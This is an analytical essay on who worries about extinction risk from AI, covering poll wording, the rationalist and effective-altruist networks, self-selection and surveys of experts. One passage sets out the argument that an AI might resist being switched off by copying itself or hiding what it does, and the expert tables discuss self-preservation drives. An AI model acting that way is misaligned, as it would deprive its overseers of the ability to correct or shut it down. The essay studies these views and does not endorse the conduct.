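# Who worries about AI risk: community, profession, politics and place

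## Kinds of concern about AI and the communities compared

Many people worry about artificial intelligence (AI), most of them about jobs, privacy or faked video. A much smaller number, many of them in a few connected communities in and around the technology industry, think there is a substantial chance that AI will kill everyone or permanently take control away from humanity. The chance of such an outcome is called extinction-level risk, or existential risk.

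People disagree about why the stronger belief clusters where it does, and they argue largely from survey figures. Those figures are easy to misread because pollsters use similar words for quite different attitudes.

### Four attitudes that surveys mix up

General concern about AI is unease about its effects on jobs, privacy, truth or daily life, with no claim that humanity is at stake. It is very common in the United States. When the polling company YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 American adults that spring, 81% were very or somewhat concerned about deepfakes (convincing faked video and audio), 81% about the erosion of privacy and 76% about AI replacing human jobs. Fewer (45%) were concerned that AI would end the human race. YouGov found a similar gap when it asked about technology in general, with 84% concerned about misinformation and 41% about a technology ending the human race.

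General concern also coexists with optimism. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier surveys, found that many respondents express both positive and negative feelings, and that the balance varies between surveys. General concern is also more than a milder fear of extinction. The research organisation Rethink Priorities polled Americans in April 2023 and found that people who expected AI to do more harm than good were especially likely to worry about it in daily life, while expecting extinction had a weaker link with worry.

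Questions about whether extinction-level risk from AI is possible produce the largest numbers. A person can believe it is possible whether they put the chance at one in ten thousand or nine in ten. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey from the end of September, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially" threaten human survival, wording that covers even a remote chance. It is also unclear whether respondents were picturing machines out of control, since 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so.

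A p(doom) is a person's stated probability of an extinction-level outcome from AI. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment science team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote publicly that AI could kill all humans and that he personally thought the chance was "more than ten per cent within the next decade" (recounted in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). His estimate specifies both an event and a deadline. People often leave out the deadline, or count a permanent loss of control as well as extinction, so two p(doom)s with the same number can mean different things.

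Asking people for their p(doom) also sorts them differently from an ordinary poll question. Someone who puts the chance of AI killing everyone at 15% holds an alarming belief, and might well change career because of it. But if a pollster asks whether extinction from AI is likely, that person would truthfully answer no, and would be counted with people who have never thought about it.

The fourth attitude is ranking AI risk as a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), an article in the American magazine The Argument, describes a national poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted from May 29 to June 3, 2026. Of these voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% listed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of respondents thought extinction was likely but did not list AI in their top two.

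If 27% of voters thought extinction likely and 25% thought so without ranking AI among their top two issues, then only about 2% both thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two. That is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely. Among the other voters, about 4 in 73, or a little over 5%, put AI in their top two. Given the rounding, the two rates could easily be equal. On these figures, voters who think AI will probably end humanity are hardly more likely than others to treat AI as a leading issue, and most of the voters who do treat it as one must have some other reason.

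Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see an effect in their own lives, and that opinion could then move quickly. He compares it to abortion, where polling did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened. He may be right, but the poll cannot test his forecast. Another explanation is that a list with only two places leaves little room for AI when someone is also worried about rent and medical bills. AI does only slightly better on a longer list. Gizmodo reported a poll in which it ranked 29th of 39 issues, though it had risen more than any other over the past year. SmarterArticles emphasizes AI's absence from the sixteen worries in Gallup's March 2026 survey, but that is weaker evidence because Gallup chose the sixteen.

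### How wording moves the figure

A well-known poll for Yahoo News produced a higher figure than The Argument's 27%. YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 American adults between October 23 and 27, 2025, and asked how likely various predictions about AI were to "come true at some point in the future". Twenty per cent said it was very likely that AI will destroy humanity and 34% said it was somewhat likely, for a combined 53% because of rounding.

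Other surveys have produced figures well above and well below both. In 2023 YouGov asked how likely several possible causes of human extinction were, including AI. Rethink Priorities designed its own poll that April, partly to check YouGov's results. In September 2026 the research firm Public First polled 2,064 adults for the news outlet POLITICO, and Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports the results.

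| Poll | When | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | The same, within 50 years | 22% |
| The Argument | May to June 2026 | Likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| YouGov | 2023 | At least somewhat likely that AI will wipe out humanity | 44% |
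| YouGov | March to April 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
| YouGov | October 2025 | At least somewhat likely that AI will destroy humanity at some point | 53% |
| Public First, in Blaze Media | September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

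Deadlines have the clearest effect. Rethink Priorities asked the same 2,444 people about the next 10 years and the next 50, and the share was more than twice as high for the longer period. YouGov's 44% came from a question with no deadline, so respondents could say yes even if they were thinking of the distant future. Part of that further increase probably comes from the answer options. Rethink Priorities offered "slightly likely", which people with a small but real worry could choose without being counted in the headline figure.

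The lack of a "not sure" option matters in a similar way. In the Yahoo News survey, the likely and unlikely answers to the question about destroying humanity add up to 100%, so every respondent counted in the total chose one or the other. YouGov offered "not sure" when it asked about the end of the human race in spring 2026, and 18% chose it.

The word "concerned" is ambiguous. Rethink Priorities pointed out that people who say they are very concerned about human extinction might mean that it is probable, that it would be terrible, or that they lie awake worrying about it. When it asked separately how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, 72% said only a little or not at all.

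Conditions in a survey question can affect the answers even more. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that half of Americans thought it very likely that such AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who fully expects those safeguards to be in place can agree with that.

The reported level of concern also depends on which answers are combined after the poll. In the POLITICO poll, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. An editor can truthfully report 17%, 37% or 63%. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) combined all three groups.

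Some respondents also seem to agree with any dramatic statement they are shown. In the Yahoo News survey, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it. Those shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents called both likely. One question earlier, 47% had said that AI would have a mostly negative effect on humanity, fewer than the 53% who went on to say that it would probably destroy humanity. AI's 44% also looks less remarkable beside other answers on YouGov's 2023 list, where 70% thought nuclear weapons at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, 62% an act of God, and 25% an alien invasion. When Rethink Priorities asked people to pick the single most likely cause of extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% nuclear war.

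Wording doesn't explain every difference between polls. YouGov has used the same wording for several years to ask how concerned people are about AI ending the human race. The combined share choosing the top two answers was 46% among 20,810 adults in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023), 36% in late 2024 according to MarketingProfs, and 45% in spring 2026. Swings of about ten points are too big to be sampling noise, so opinion changes, or at least people's mood when they answer does. The Argument and Yahoo News polls were also seven months apart, and one sampled registered voters while the other sampled all adults. Measuring how much of the 26-point gap comes from the wording would require putting each version to a random half of one sample, which nobody has done. It seems safest to put little weight on the absolute level of any of these figures and more on differences between groups who answered the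 same question at the same time.

### The communities

Rationalists are the community that grew up around LessWrong, a website the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and its essays on reasoning and AI. They were arguing about machines that might escape human control long before chatbots worked well. They habitually attach explicit probabilities to their beliefs, so talk of p(doom) comes naturally to them.

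Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to choose how to do the most good. It took shape around 2010, partly among philosophers in Oxford. Many of its members care mainly about global poverty or farm animals, while others prioritize AI risk.

The AI safety community is the network of researchers, funders and writers whose main aim is to reduce extinction-level risk from AI. It overlaps heavily with the rationalists and effective altruists, although many people work on the problem without identifying as either.

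Machine-learning researchers, who build and study systems that learn from data, are a far larger group. They work in universities and companies worldwide, and most have no tie to the safety community. The staff of AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind come from both groups. They see new systems before the public does and often have a financial stake in them, so people describe their views both as inside knowledge and as marketing.

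AI ethics researchers study the harm that AI systems do now, for example through discrimination, surveillance or the treatment of workers. Many of them think talk of extinction draws attention away from these harms. When warnings from Anthropic staff made the news in September 2026, Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute called Terminator scenarios a large distraction from real issues, SmarterArticles reports. A researcher like her may worry a great deal about AI but very little about extinction, and a survey that asks only whether people are "worried about AI" would group her with Hubinger.

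Accelerationists want people to develop AI faster and regard warnings of catastrophe as harmful in themselves. The best-known strand is effective accelerationism, whose name parodies "effective altruism". It spread on social media from 2022, and some technology investors and founders sympathize with it.

Arguments about these groups often depend on what "elite" means. The word can refer to people with power or credentials, such as presidents, chief executives and professors, or to a small, educated subculture whose members may have neither, such as a programmer who writes on LessWrong in the evenings. The claim that AI risk is an elite worry could be true in one sense and false in the other. People with power also disagree with each other about the risk. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for deliberately pacing the growth of AI's capabilities, and President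 Trump, when a reporter asked whether he had concerns about extinction, said he had none.

### Why comparisons between groups go wrong

Even with a good question, a gap between two groups may be a composition effect, which is a difference caused by who belongs to the groups rather than by the trait being compared. A seaside town full of pensioners has a higher death rate than a university town because its residents are older. If rationalists are mostly young men who write software, the fair comparison is with other young men who write software, and only the gap that remains could come from being a rationalist.

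Self-selection happens when people join a group, or answer a survey, because they already hold the view being measured. People who think extinction from AI is very unlikely have little reason to spend a career preventing it, so AI safety researchers would have high p(doom)s even if the field never changed anyone's mind. Self-selection can also lower a group's average level of worry. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought the company was gambling with people's lives, and each departure like his leaves the remaining staff a little less worried on average.

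Nonresponse bias arises when the people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who do not. A hotel that emails a feedback form to every guest will hear mostly from guests who were delighted or furious. Pollsters correct for part of this bias by weighting. YouGov draws its respondents from a panel of volunteers and adjusts the results for age, education, past vote and other factors. This helps if too few young men reply, but not if the young men who reply to a questionnaire about AI care more about AI than the ones who ignore it.

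There are three rival explanations for who worries about extinction-level risk. The first is that strong concern is a belief of a single community, and people acquire it by joining that community or spending time with its members. The second is that concern comes from understanding the technology, so the people who know most about AI have the best reasons to fear it. The third is that dismissal is as tribal as concern, because people on both sides weigh the evidence in ways that let them keep the beliefs that mark them as members of their own group.

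## The view that strong concern is the belief of one community

People who hold this view claim that a high estimate of extinction-level risk spreads much as a political creed does, from person to person inside one network. The network gives its members nearly everything they need to keep believing it, including books, vocabulary, friends, a salary and an audience. A computer science student who never meets these people might follow the news about AI and worry about jobs, while one who joins the campus reading group comes away with a p(doom), an estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. People who hold this view don't usually claim that the worriers are stupid or insincere.

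Hardly any of the voters who expected extinction in The Argument's poll ranked AI as a leading issue. People who give extinction a substantial probability and rearrange their careers around it are rare. They aren't spread randomly through the population, and many of them know each other.

Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement and worked on AI safety before becoming one of its harshest critics, takes the argument furthest. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru group effective altruism and rationalism with other movements such as transhumanism, which aims to take people beyond their biological limits. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Torres argued that profit alone doesn't explain why the leading AI companies exist, because DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew out of these movements and their idea of machine superintelligence.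 On this account, hope for an AI utopia and fear of an AI apocalypse are parts of one belief, which both the people building the technology and the people warning about it took from these movements.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) presents a less sweeping version of this view. It describes AI safety as a dynamic but insular community that developed mainly outside universities, with its own terminology and sources, and with overlapping funders. Many insiders would accept most of that description.

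### How the network formed

The network began with a few people writing online. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He was twenty and wanted to build superhuman AI as soon as possible. Over the next few years he concluded that such a system would be dangerous by default, and the institute changed its purpose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had taken part in the same transhumanist mailing lists as Yudkowsky, founded the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford in 2005. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the whole field of AI safety to these two men.

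After 2009, Yudkowsky's readers argued with each other on LessWrong, which later led them to meet in person. Many moved to the San Francisco Bay Area and rented houses together, so a member's housemates might also be colleagues.

Effective altruism brought more people and far more money. Toby Ord and William MacAskill, both philosophers at Oxford, launched Giving What We Can in 2009, asking people to pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours followed in 2011. Early members mostly cared about global poverty, but asking which problem it would do the most good to solve led some of them to Bostrom. He argued that if humanity could last for millions of years, even a small cut in the chance of extinction would be enormously valuable. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wider audience, including Elon Musk.

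A handful of donors paid for much of what came next. Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, gave early support to the Singularity Institute. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna became the field's largest funders through Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The Future of Life Institute set up doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships named after Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. *An appraisal of the Future of Life Institute* credits the institute with clarifying which academics wanted to work on the problem and what they specialised in. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried started the FTX Future Fund, which made large grants for less than a year before his exchange went bankrupt.

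The same circles helped create the companies they now warn about. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once wrote that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had got many people interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

### The Princeton study

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton University, is the most detailed outside account of the network. It appeared in 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the internet-studies journal First Monday. Ahmed had been meeting people in the network since her doctoral years at Berkeley, and she told Hendrix that they had always seemed to her tightly clustered but not mainstream. When Bankman-Fried's money arrived, she wanted to know what effect it would have.

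An epistemic culture, a term from the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, is the set of practices by which a group produces knowledge and passes it on. *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (Ahmed 2023) examines this community's epistemic culture. Starting in spring 2022, the team read the founding texts on existential risk and traced their links to effective altruism. They also listed the research, fellowships, community events and institutions that funders were paying for, beginning with the FTX Future Fund, and described what the money had produced.

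They found four activities that reinforce one another. The first, web forums and career advice, brings people into the field. Someone reads *Superintelligence*, looks for others who take it seriously, finds LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum, and then finds a job through 80,000 Hours. Forecasting adds urgency, because people in the field take it as a sign of danger when a model reaches a milestone sooner than a forecaster predicted. Technical research turns the moral concern into problems that a programmer can work on, such as aligning AI systems with human values. Prize competitions, some with pools of up to $1 million, draw in outsiders, and organisers increasingly attach them to ordinary computer science conferences.

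In a later interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said that recruits came mainly from computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics, physics and philosophy. They shared a small canon that included *Superintelligence*, MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* and Ord's *The Precipice*. The community had also built its own philanthropies, think tanks and polling organisations. She worries that it could become an "epistemic monoculture" that crowds out other ways of thinking about AI. She says a growing number of newcomers have no tie to effective altruism, but even they have to pass through institutions that it shaped.

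The study is convincing about how the belief could spread, but less useful for estimating how many people got it through the network. It started from one funder's list of grants, so the people it found were bound to share a funder. Ahmed herself told Hendrix that some of the grantees were computer science professors who used the money to get out of teaching for a term and didn't look into the donor's ideology. The team also didn't measure what members believed before they joined.

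### Who belongs

The effective altruism community has no membership list, so the best figures come from voluntary surveys. One of these is Rethink Priorities' Effective Altruism Survey, and 2,078 people answered its 2024 edition. Of those who gave their gender, 69% were men and 26% women. Three quarters described themselves as white, and the median age was 31. Nearly 30% of those who named a university had attended one ranked in the world's top 25.

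Few of the survey's respondents were libertarians or lived in the Bay Area. Seventy per cent placed themselves on the left, 12% in the centre, 7% as libertarians and under 5% on the right. About 34% lived in the United States and 13.5% in Britain. Most lived outside any major hub, with 6.7% in London and 5.7% in the Bay Area. But the most committed members are more concentrated. In Oxford, 72% of respondents put themselves in the survey's highest category of engagement.

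Not all of these effective altruists work on AI or worry about it. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that about 70% of respondents to the same survey rated AI risk as a top or near-top priority, roughly the same share as for global health and poverty. Rethink Priorities warns that it can't tell how representative its respondents are, and suspects that less involved people tend not to reply.

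The rationalists overlap with this group but have their own surveys. LessWrong's surveys have for years found that its readers are overwhelmingly male and mostly non-religious, and that many work in computing. The largest recent survey comes from Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander that many rationalists read. *ACX Survey Results 2024* reports 5,981 participants, almost three times as many as in the effective altruists' survey, although reading a blog is a much weaker tie than belonging to a movement.

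### Why agreement inside the field might mean little

The sceptical argument can be put in four steps:

1. People join the AI safety community because they are already disposed to think that AI might destroy humanity.
2. Once they are in, the belief brings them status, friends and work.
3. Members who come to doubt it tend to leave.
4. So the fact that members agree is weak evidence that they are right.

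Suppose 1,000 capable people each spend a month studying the arguments. If the arguments are good, 600 are convinced, but if they are poor, only 60 are. Suppose also that only convinced people take the field's 50 jobs. A survey of the field will find that all 50 are worried in either case, so it can't show whether the arguments are good. To judge them, we would need to know how many people studied the arguments and weren't convinced, and the survey leaves those people out.

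This depends on the filter being very strong. If convinced people are ten times as likely to join as unconvinced ones, about 94% of the field will be worried when the arguments are good and about 39% when they are poor, so a poll of members is still good evidence about the quality of the arguments. If convinced people are a hundred times as likely to join, the figures are 99% and 86%, and the poll is much weaker evidence.

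Sceptics often compare AI safety researchers with philosophers of religion. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 72% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with about 15% of philosophers overall. Hardly anyone concludes from this that God probably exists. The natural explanation is that believers are more likely than atheists to find the subject worth a career. The same self-selection could account for much of the concern among AI safety researchers.

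The comparison with religious philosophers works well for career choice but less well for the origin of the belief. Most religious philosophers presumably had their faith long before they read any philosophy, often from their parents, whereas effective altruists first got involved at an average age of about 27. Claims about AI risk also concern machines that people can build and test, so new evidence keeps appearing that could move opinion in either direction.

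### How well the premises hold up

Prior disposition clearly matters, but the history of effective altruism suggests that it doesn't fully explain concern about AI. Global poverty dominated the movement's early surveys, and concern about AI has risen steadily since Rethink Priorities began asking about it. Probably some people who joined for other reasons changed their minds, and newcomers with different interests replaced others. Yudkowsky himself was enthusiastic about AI before he came to fear it.

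Ballan reports that engagement with effective altruism is by far the strongest predictor of what people prioritize, with the most engaged giving more weight to AI risk. Gender and other demographic traits matter much less. Members may absorb the belief from each other, but the result fits equally well with people who already fear AI getting more involved, and a survey taken at a single moment can't separate the two. Respondents who defer to mainstream experts also tend to give AI risk a lower priority. A critic can take that as a sign of insularity, but the same pattern would appear if those who prioritize AI risk had studied the question and thought the mainstream was wrong.

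There is good evidence, some of it from insiders, that the belief brings rewards. *Why field builders need more skin in the game* criticises the argument that people multiply their impact by recruiting two others like themselves, which it calls the field's "pyramid scheme argument". *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* raises the concern that people in reading groups skim the texts and come away believing the conclusions without understanding the arguments. Employers also select for belief. After three people left a forecasting organisation for a venture that would speed up AI, *casebash's Shortform* argued that the community should be more careful about whom it hires.

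The same episode shows that people have incentives both to worry about AI and not to. The community offers worried people friends, respect and a decent salary. But those three people could do better by leaving, and a talented machine-learning engineer who doesn't fear extinction can earn much more by building AI. Some AI companies also pay people who are worried.

The weakest evidence is for the claim that doubters leave. Torres did, and so did the three forecasters. But the Effective Altruism Survey reaches only people who have stayed, and they rate their likelihood of still being involved in three years at about 5.5 out of 7 on average. Around 40% fewer people answered the survey's gender question in 2024 than in 2022. Some of the missing respondents may have left after Bankman-Fried's collapse, and others may have been tired of surveys. Some doubters also stay. Ahmed told Hendrix that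 she kept meeting people in effective-altruist merchandise who said they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community. Their friendships kept them there despite their doubts, which supports the claim about social rewards and counts against the claim that doubters leave.

A related worry is that the community doesn't check its own work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that by building an intellectual ecosystem outside academia, researchers left behind academia's problems and perhaps some of its strengths. Ahmed similarly complained to Overthink that members post research on forums without peer review and others quickly build on it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports a pilot check of ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim, although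 nine discussed their limitations seriously. This is weak evidence, since one coder assessed only ten papers, and the same work says that independent replication is also uncommon in mainstream AI research. The ten were also technical papers about present-day systems, while a p(doom) rests mostly on other kinds of argument.

### How much members agree

The four-step argument assumes there is agreement to explain. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in existential-risk work, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%.

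The answers ranged from 5% to 95%. A quarter of respondents said 14% or less, a quarter said 50% or more, and nine of the 59 said at least 70%. The answers varied partly because the question covered every cause of catastrophe, not only AI, and didn't define disempowerment. One respondent put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a serious possibility. Another wouldn't consider humanity disempowered if human preferences still had a major influence on the future.

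They also disagreed about what to do. Of the 59, 43 said the community should put more resources into the danger that a group of people would use AI to seize lasting power. Overall, they leaned slightly towards putting fewer resources into the field's traditional fear, that AI systems themselves would take control. Those who expected AGI by 2032 wanted more resources for this, while those who expected it later wanted fewer.

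*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) found similar divisions in 17 interviews with AI safety experts. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what people want, but more of them opposed the standard views than McLean had expected. In the interviews, which ran from March 2023 to February 2024, McLean asked people to answer from their own model of the world and to defer to others as little as possible. This was a sensible precaution because critics suspect people in the field of borrowing their opinions, but it has limits, since people can't fully tell which of their opinions came from others.

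So the attendees don't all agree about AI risk. However, everyone who let their answers to the summit survey be published put the risk at 5% or more, and 5% was about the median estimate among AI researchers in a large 2023 survey. One would expect this if the filter selects for people who take the risk seriously at all, but leaves them free to disagree about everything beyond that.

One critic within the field said the survey had an echo-chamber problem. He said the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos by some of the most central figures, polled them, and presented the result as the view of the field's leaders. He guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. The organisers replied that attendees' votes had decided which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading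 them. But they agreed that an event about existential risk selects for people who worry about it. The 25% figure is useful as a description of what this circle thinks, but it shouldn't count as an expert estimate of the risk.

### The older idea and the outsiders

The fear of losing control to machines is older than any of these institutions. Alan Turing said in 1951 that once machines could think, people should expect them to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in a 1960 essay that more efficient machines would bring the "dominance of the machine" nearer, as Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* recounts. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described a machine that could design better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". He said it would be the last invention people needed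 to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Three eminent scientists reached the central worry decades before LessWrong existed, by thinking about what capable machines would be like. This is a real problem for Torres's claim that without these ideologies we almost certainly wouldn't be talking about AGI today. It is less of a problem for the modest version of the view, because none of the three attached a probability to human extinction or urged young people to devote their careers to preventing it. The probability estimates, the sense of a deadline and the career path all came later, and they cluster in one network.

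Recent converts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are better evidence. They did much of the research behind modern neural networks, and neither became known through LessWrong or effective altruism. Hinton left Google in May 2023 and said that AI might overtake human intelligence much sooner than he had believed. Bengio began to warn of catastrophe the same year, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* quotes him as demanding "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about". Neither needed the community for jobs, status or friends. They changed their minds around the time chatbots became startlingly good, which suggests that progress in AI influenced them more than social pressure did.

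Hinton and Bengio show that a person can come to strong concern without first joining the community, which the strictest version of the view rules out. Beyond that, two people are limited evidence. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun, who thinks fears of extinction are badly mistaken and whose opinion should count if theirs do. They also did not reach their conclusions in isolation. The community's arguments had been in print for years, and Hinton's former student Ilya Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI, where worry about superintelligence was present from the start. Bengio has since become a leading figure on the worried side. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) calls him an influential spokesperson for existential risk and AI safety, and notes that in 2024 he was appointed to chair one of the European Commission's working groups on a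 code of practice for general-purpose AI.

When Ahmed published her account in 2023, one reader replied that AI risk had begun to interest much bigger groups, such as computer security specialists, and that these newcomers would soon outnumber the people already involved. If that happens, surveys of people who work on AI safety will be weaker evidence about effective altruism than they used to be.

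### From persuading elites to reaching the public

For most of its history the community tried to win over small numbers of influential people. It recruited at leading universities, placed researchers in AI companies and paid for people to work in government. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the First Monday issue, told Hendrix that effective-altruist and longtermist non-profits were spending $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress. The approach got results. Britain held an international AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and the following May a bipartisan group of senators published a plan for AI policy that included a section on safeguarding against AI risks. Frazier took that section as a sign of the community's political influence in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (2024).

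Since then it has put much more effort into reaching everyone else. In 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers, and 80,000 Hours, which had just shifted its main focus to AGI, started a YouTube channel that soon drew millions of views. The Future of Life Institute and the campaign group ControlAI began to fund or sponsor independent online creators who already had audiences. Priorities have moved too. In the 2026 summit survey, attendees put advocacy and policy at the top when asked which kinds of work most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14 options.

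Some people think the change came late. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a technical community warned of the danger before it had built a broad coalition that could turn people's anxiety and anger into political action. The article followed a violent attack whose motive it traces to the same "doomer" writings that had inspired Altman to found OpenAI. People in AI safety condemned the attack, but some members of the public who dislike AI celebrated it. A reader who wrote to Transformer blamed the way the community communicates, with raw technical papers and appeals to billions of future lives but few human stories. Popular creators are an obvious way to address that.

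Mass outreach will make the one-community view harder to test in one respect. If a million people hear the argument from creators funded by the same few organisations, their agreement is not a million independent judgments. But these viewers are much less self-selected than people who join reading groups, and agreeing with a video doesn't bring anyone a job, a housemate or an invitation to a summit. If strong concern lasts among them for years, social reward will be a poor explanation for it.

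## The view that concern comes from understanding AI

Paul Graham, who co-founded the start-up investor Y Combinator, has claimed that AI risk is unusual because people who understand AI well worry more about it than others do. Experts on vaccines or nuclear power are generally less worried about those technologies than the public. If AI experts are more worried than the public, that is a reason to take the worry seriously, and people may join the worried community because they have understood something about AI.

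In *Is this true?*, a LessWrong reader who had never seen data for the claim that concern comes from understanding AI asked whether any existed. One commenter cited two surveys and saw no great difference between AI researchers and the public. In a 2022 survey, researchers gave extinction a median probability of 5%, and in an older poll, 12% of Americans said the effects of advanced AI would be extremely bad. These figures don't show which group worries more, because the first is a probability and the second is a share of people.

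Other commenters answered from experience. One found AI researchers far more willing than other people to support a moratorium on more capable systems. Another had the opposite impression, because friends outside the technology industry accepted the danger quite easily. This commenter guessed that these friends didn't mind looking like Luddites and that nobody was insulting their work.

In the most useful reply, someone asked the first of these two where they had met the AI researchers and where they had met everyone else. The reply warned of collider bias, a distortion that arises when people get into a sample by different routes. Suppose one person in ten worries about extinction, whether or not they work in AI. You met your AI friends on a forum about extinction, and eight in ten of them are worried, while everyone else you know is family, of whom one in ten is worried. Worry will look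 eight times as common among people who work in AI, although the job makes no difference.

Another commenter wanted a control group of machine-learning researchers who had come to fear AI independently of LessWrong, but believed there were almost none. Hinton and Bengio would probably qualify, but two people are too few for a control group.

### Why people who know more might worry more

"Understanding AI" can mean at least three things: knowing how the systems work, knowing the arguments that they could become dangerous, or having used models the public hasn't seen. Graham's claim could be true of one kind of understanding and false of another.

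The best case for this view starts with employees' early access to AI models. Companies test models before releasing them and keep some internal. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model more powerful than any it had released, according to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Employees therefore learn what AI can do before anyone else, and some find it alarming. Matthew Rahtz, an engineer at Google, had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities and still called the recent pace of progress a shock, in a comment on the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Stephanie Chan, also at Google, has worked in AI for a decade and wrote that progress keeps surprising her however often she updates her predictions. If experienced people keep being surprised by how fast AI improves, outsiders with older information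 are probably underestimating it too.

The case also rests on the arguments about AI risk themselves. A common reason for not worrying is that people can always switch off a misbehaving machine. The standard reply is that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal afterwards, and a capable enough system might copy itself or hide what it was doing before anyone switched it off. People can reject this reply, but they haven't really considered the question until they've heard it. If many people dismiss AI risk because of objections like this one, studying the subject would make people more worried on average, and for good reasons.

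### Field's survey of experts

The most direct evidence on this comes from a small survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Field emailed 1,090 people with machine-learning experience or publications, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Most of the people invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Field also wrote to around 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the safety researchers on ERA, a Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey.

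Respondents rated how well they knew eight technical terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety. They also rated their agreement with nine statements, which Field based on objections that AI experts had raised in 42 earlier interviews.

The answers fell into two clusters, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". People who thought that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that we could always turn off a badly behaved AI. They also tended to want AGI sooner and to know fewer safety terms. In the second cluster, people expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The clusters only show which answers tended to go together, so many respondents will have held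 a mixture of the two views.

The professional groups differed a good deal on some statements and hardly at all on others. The averages below are on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
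| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

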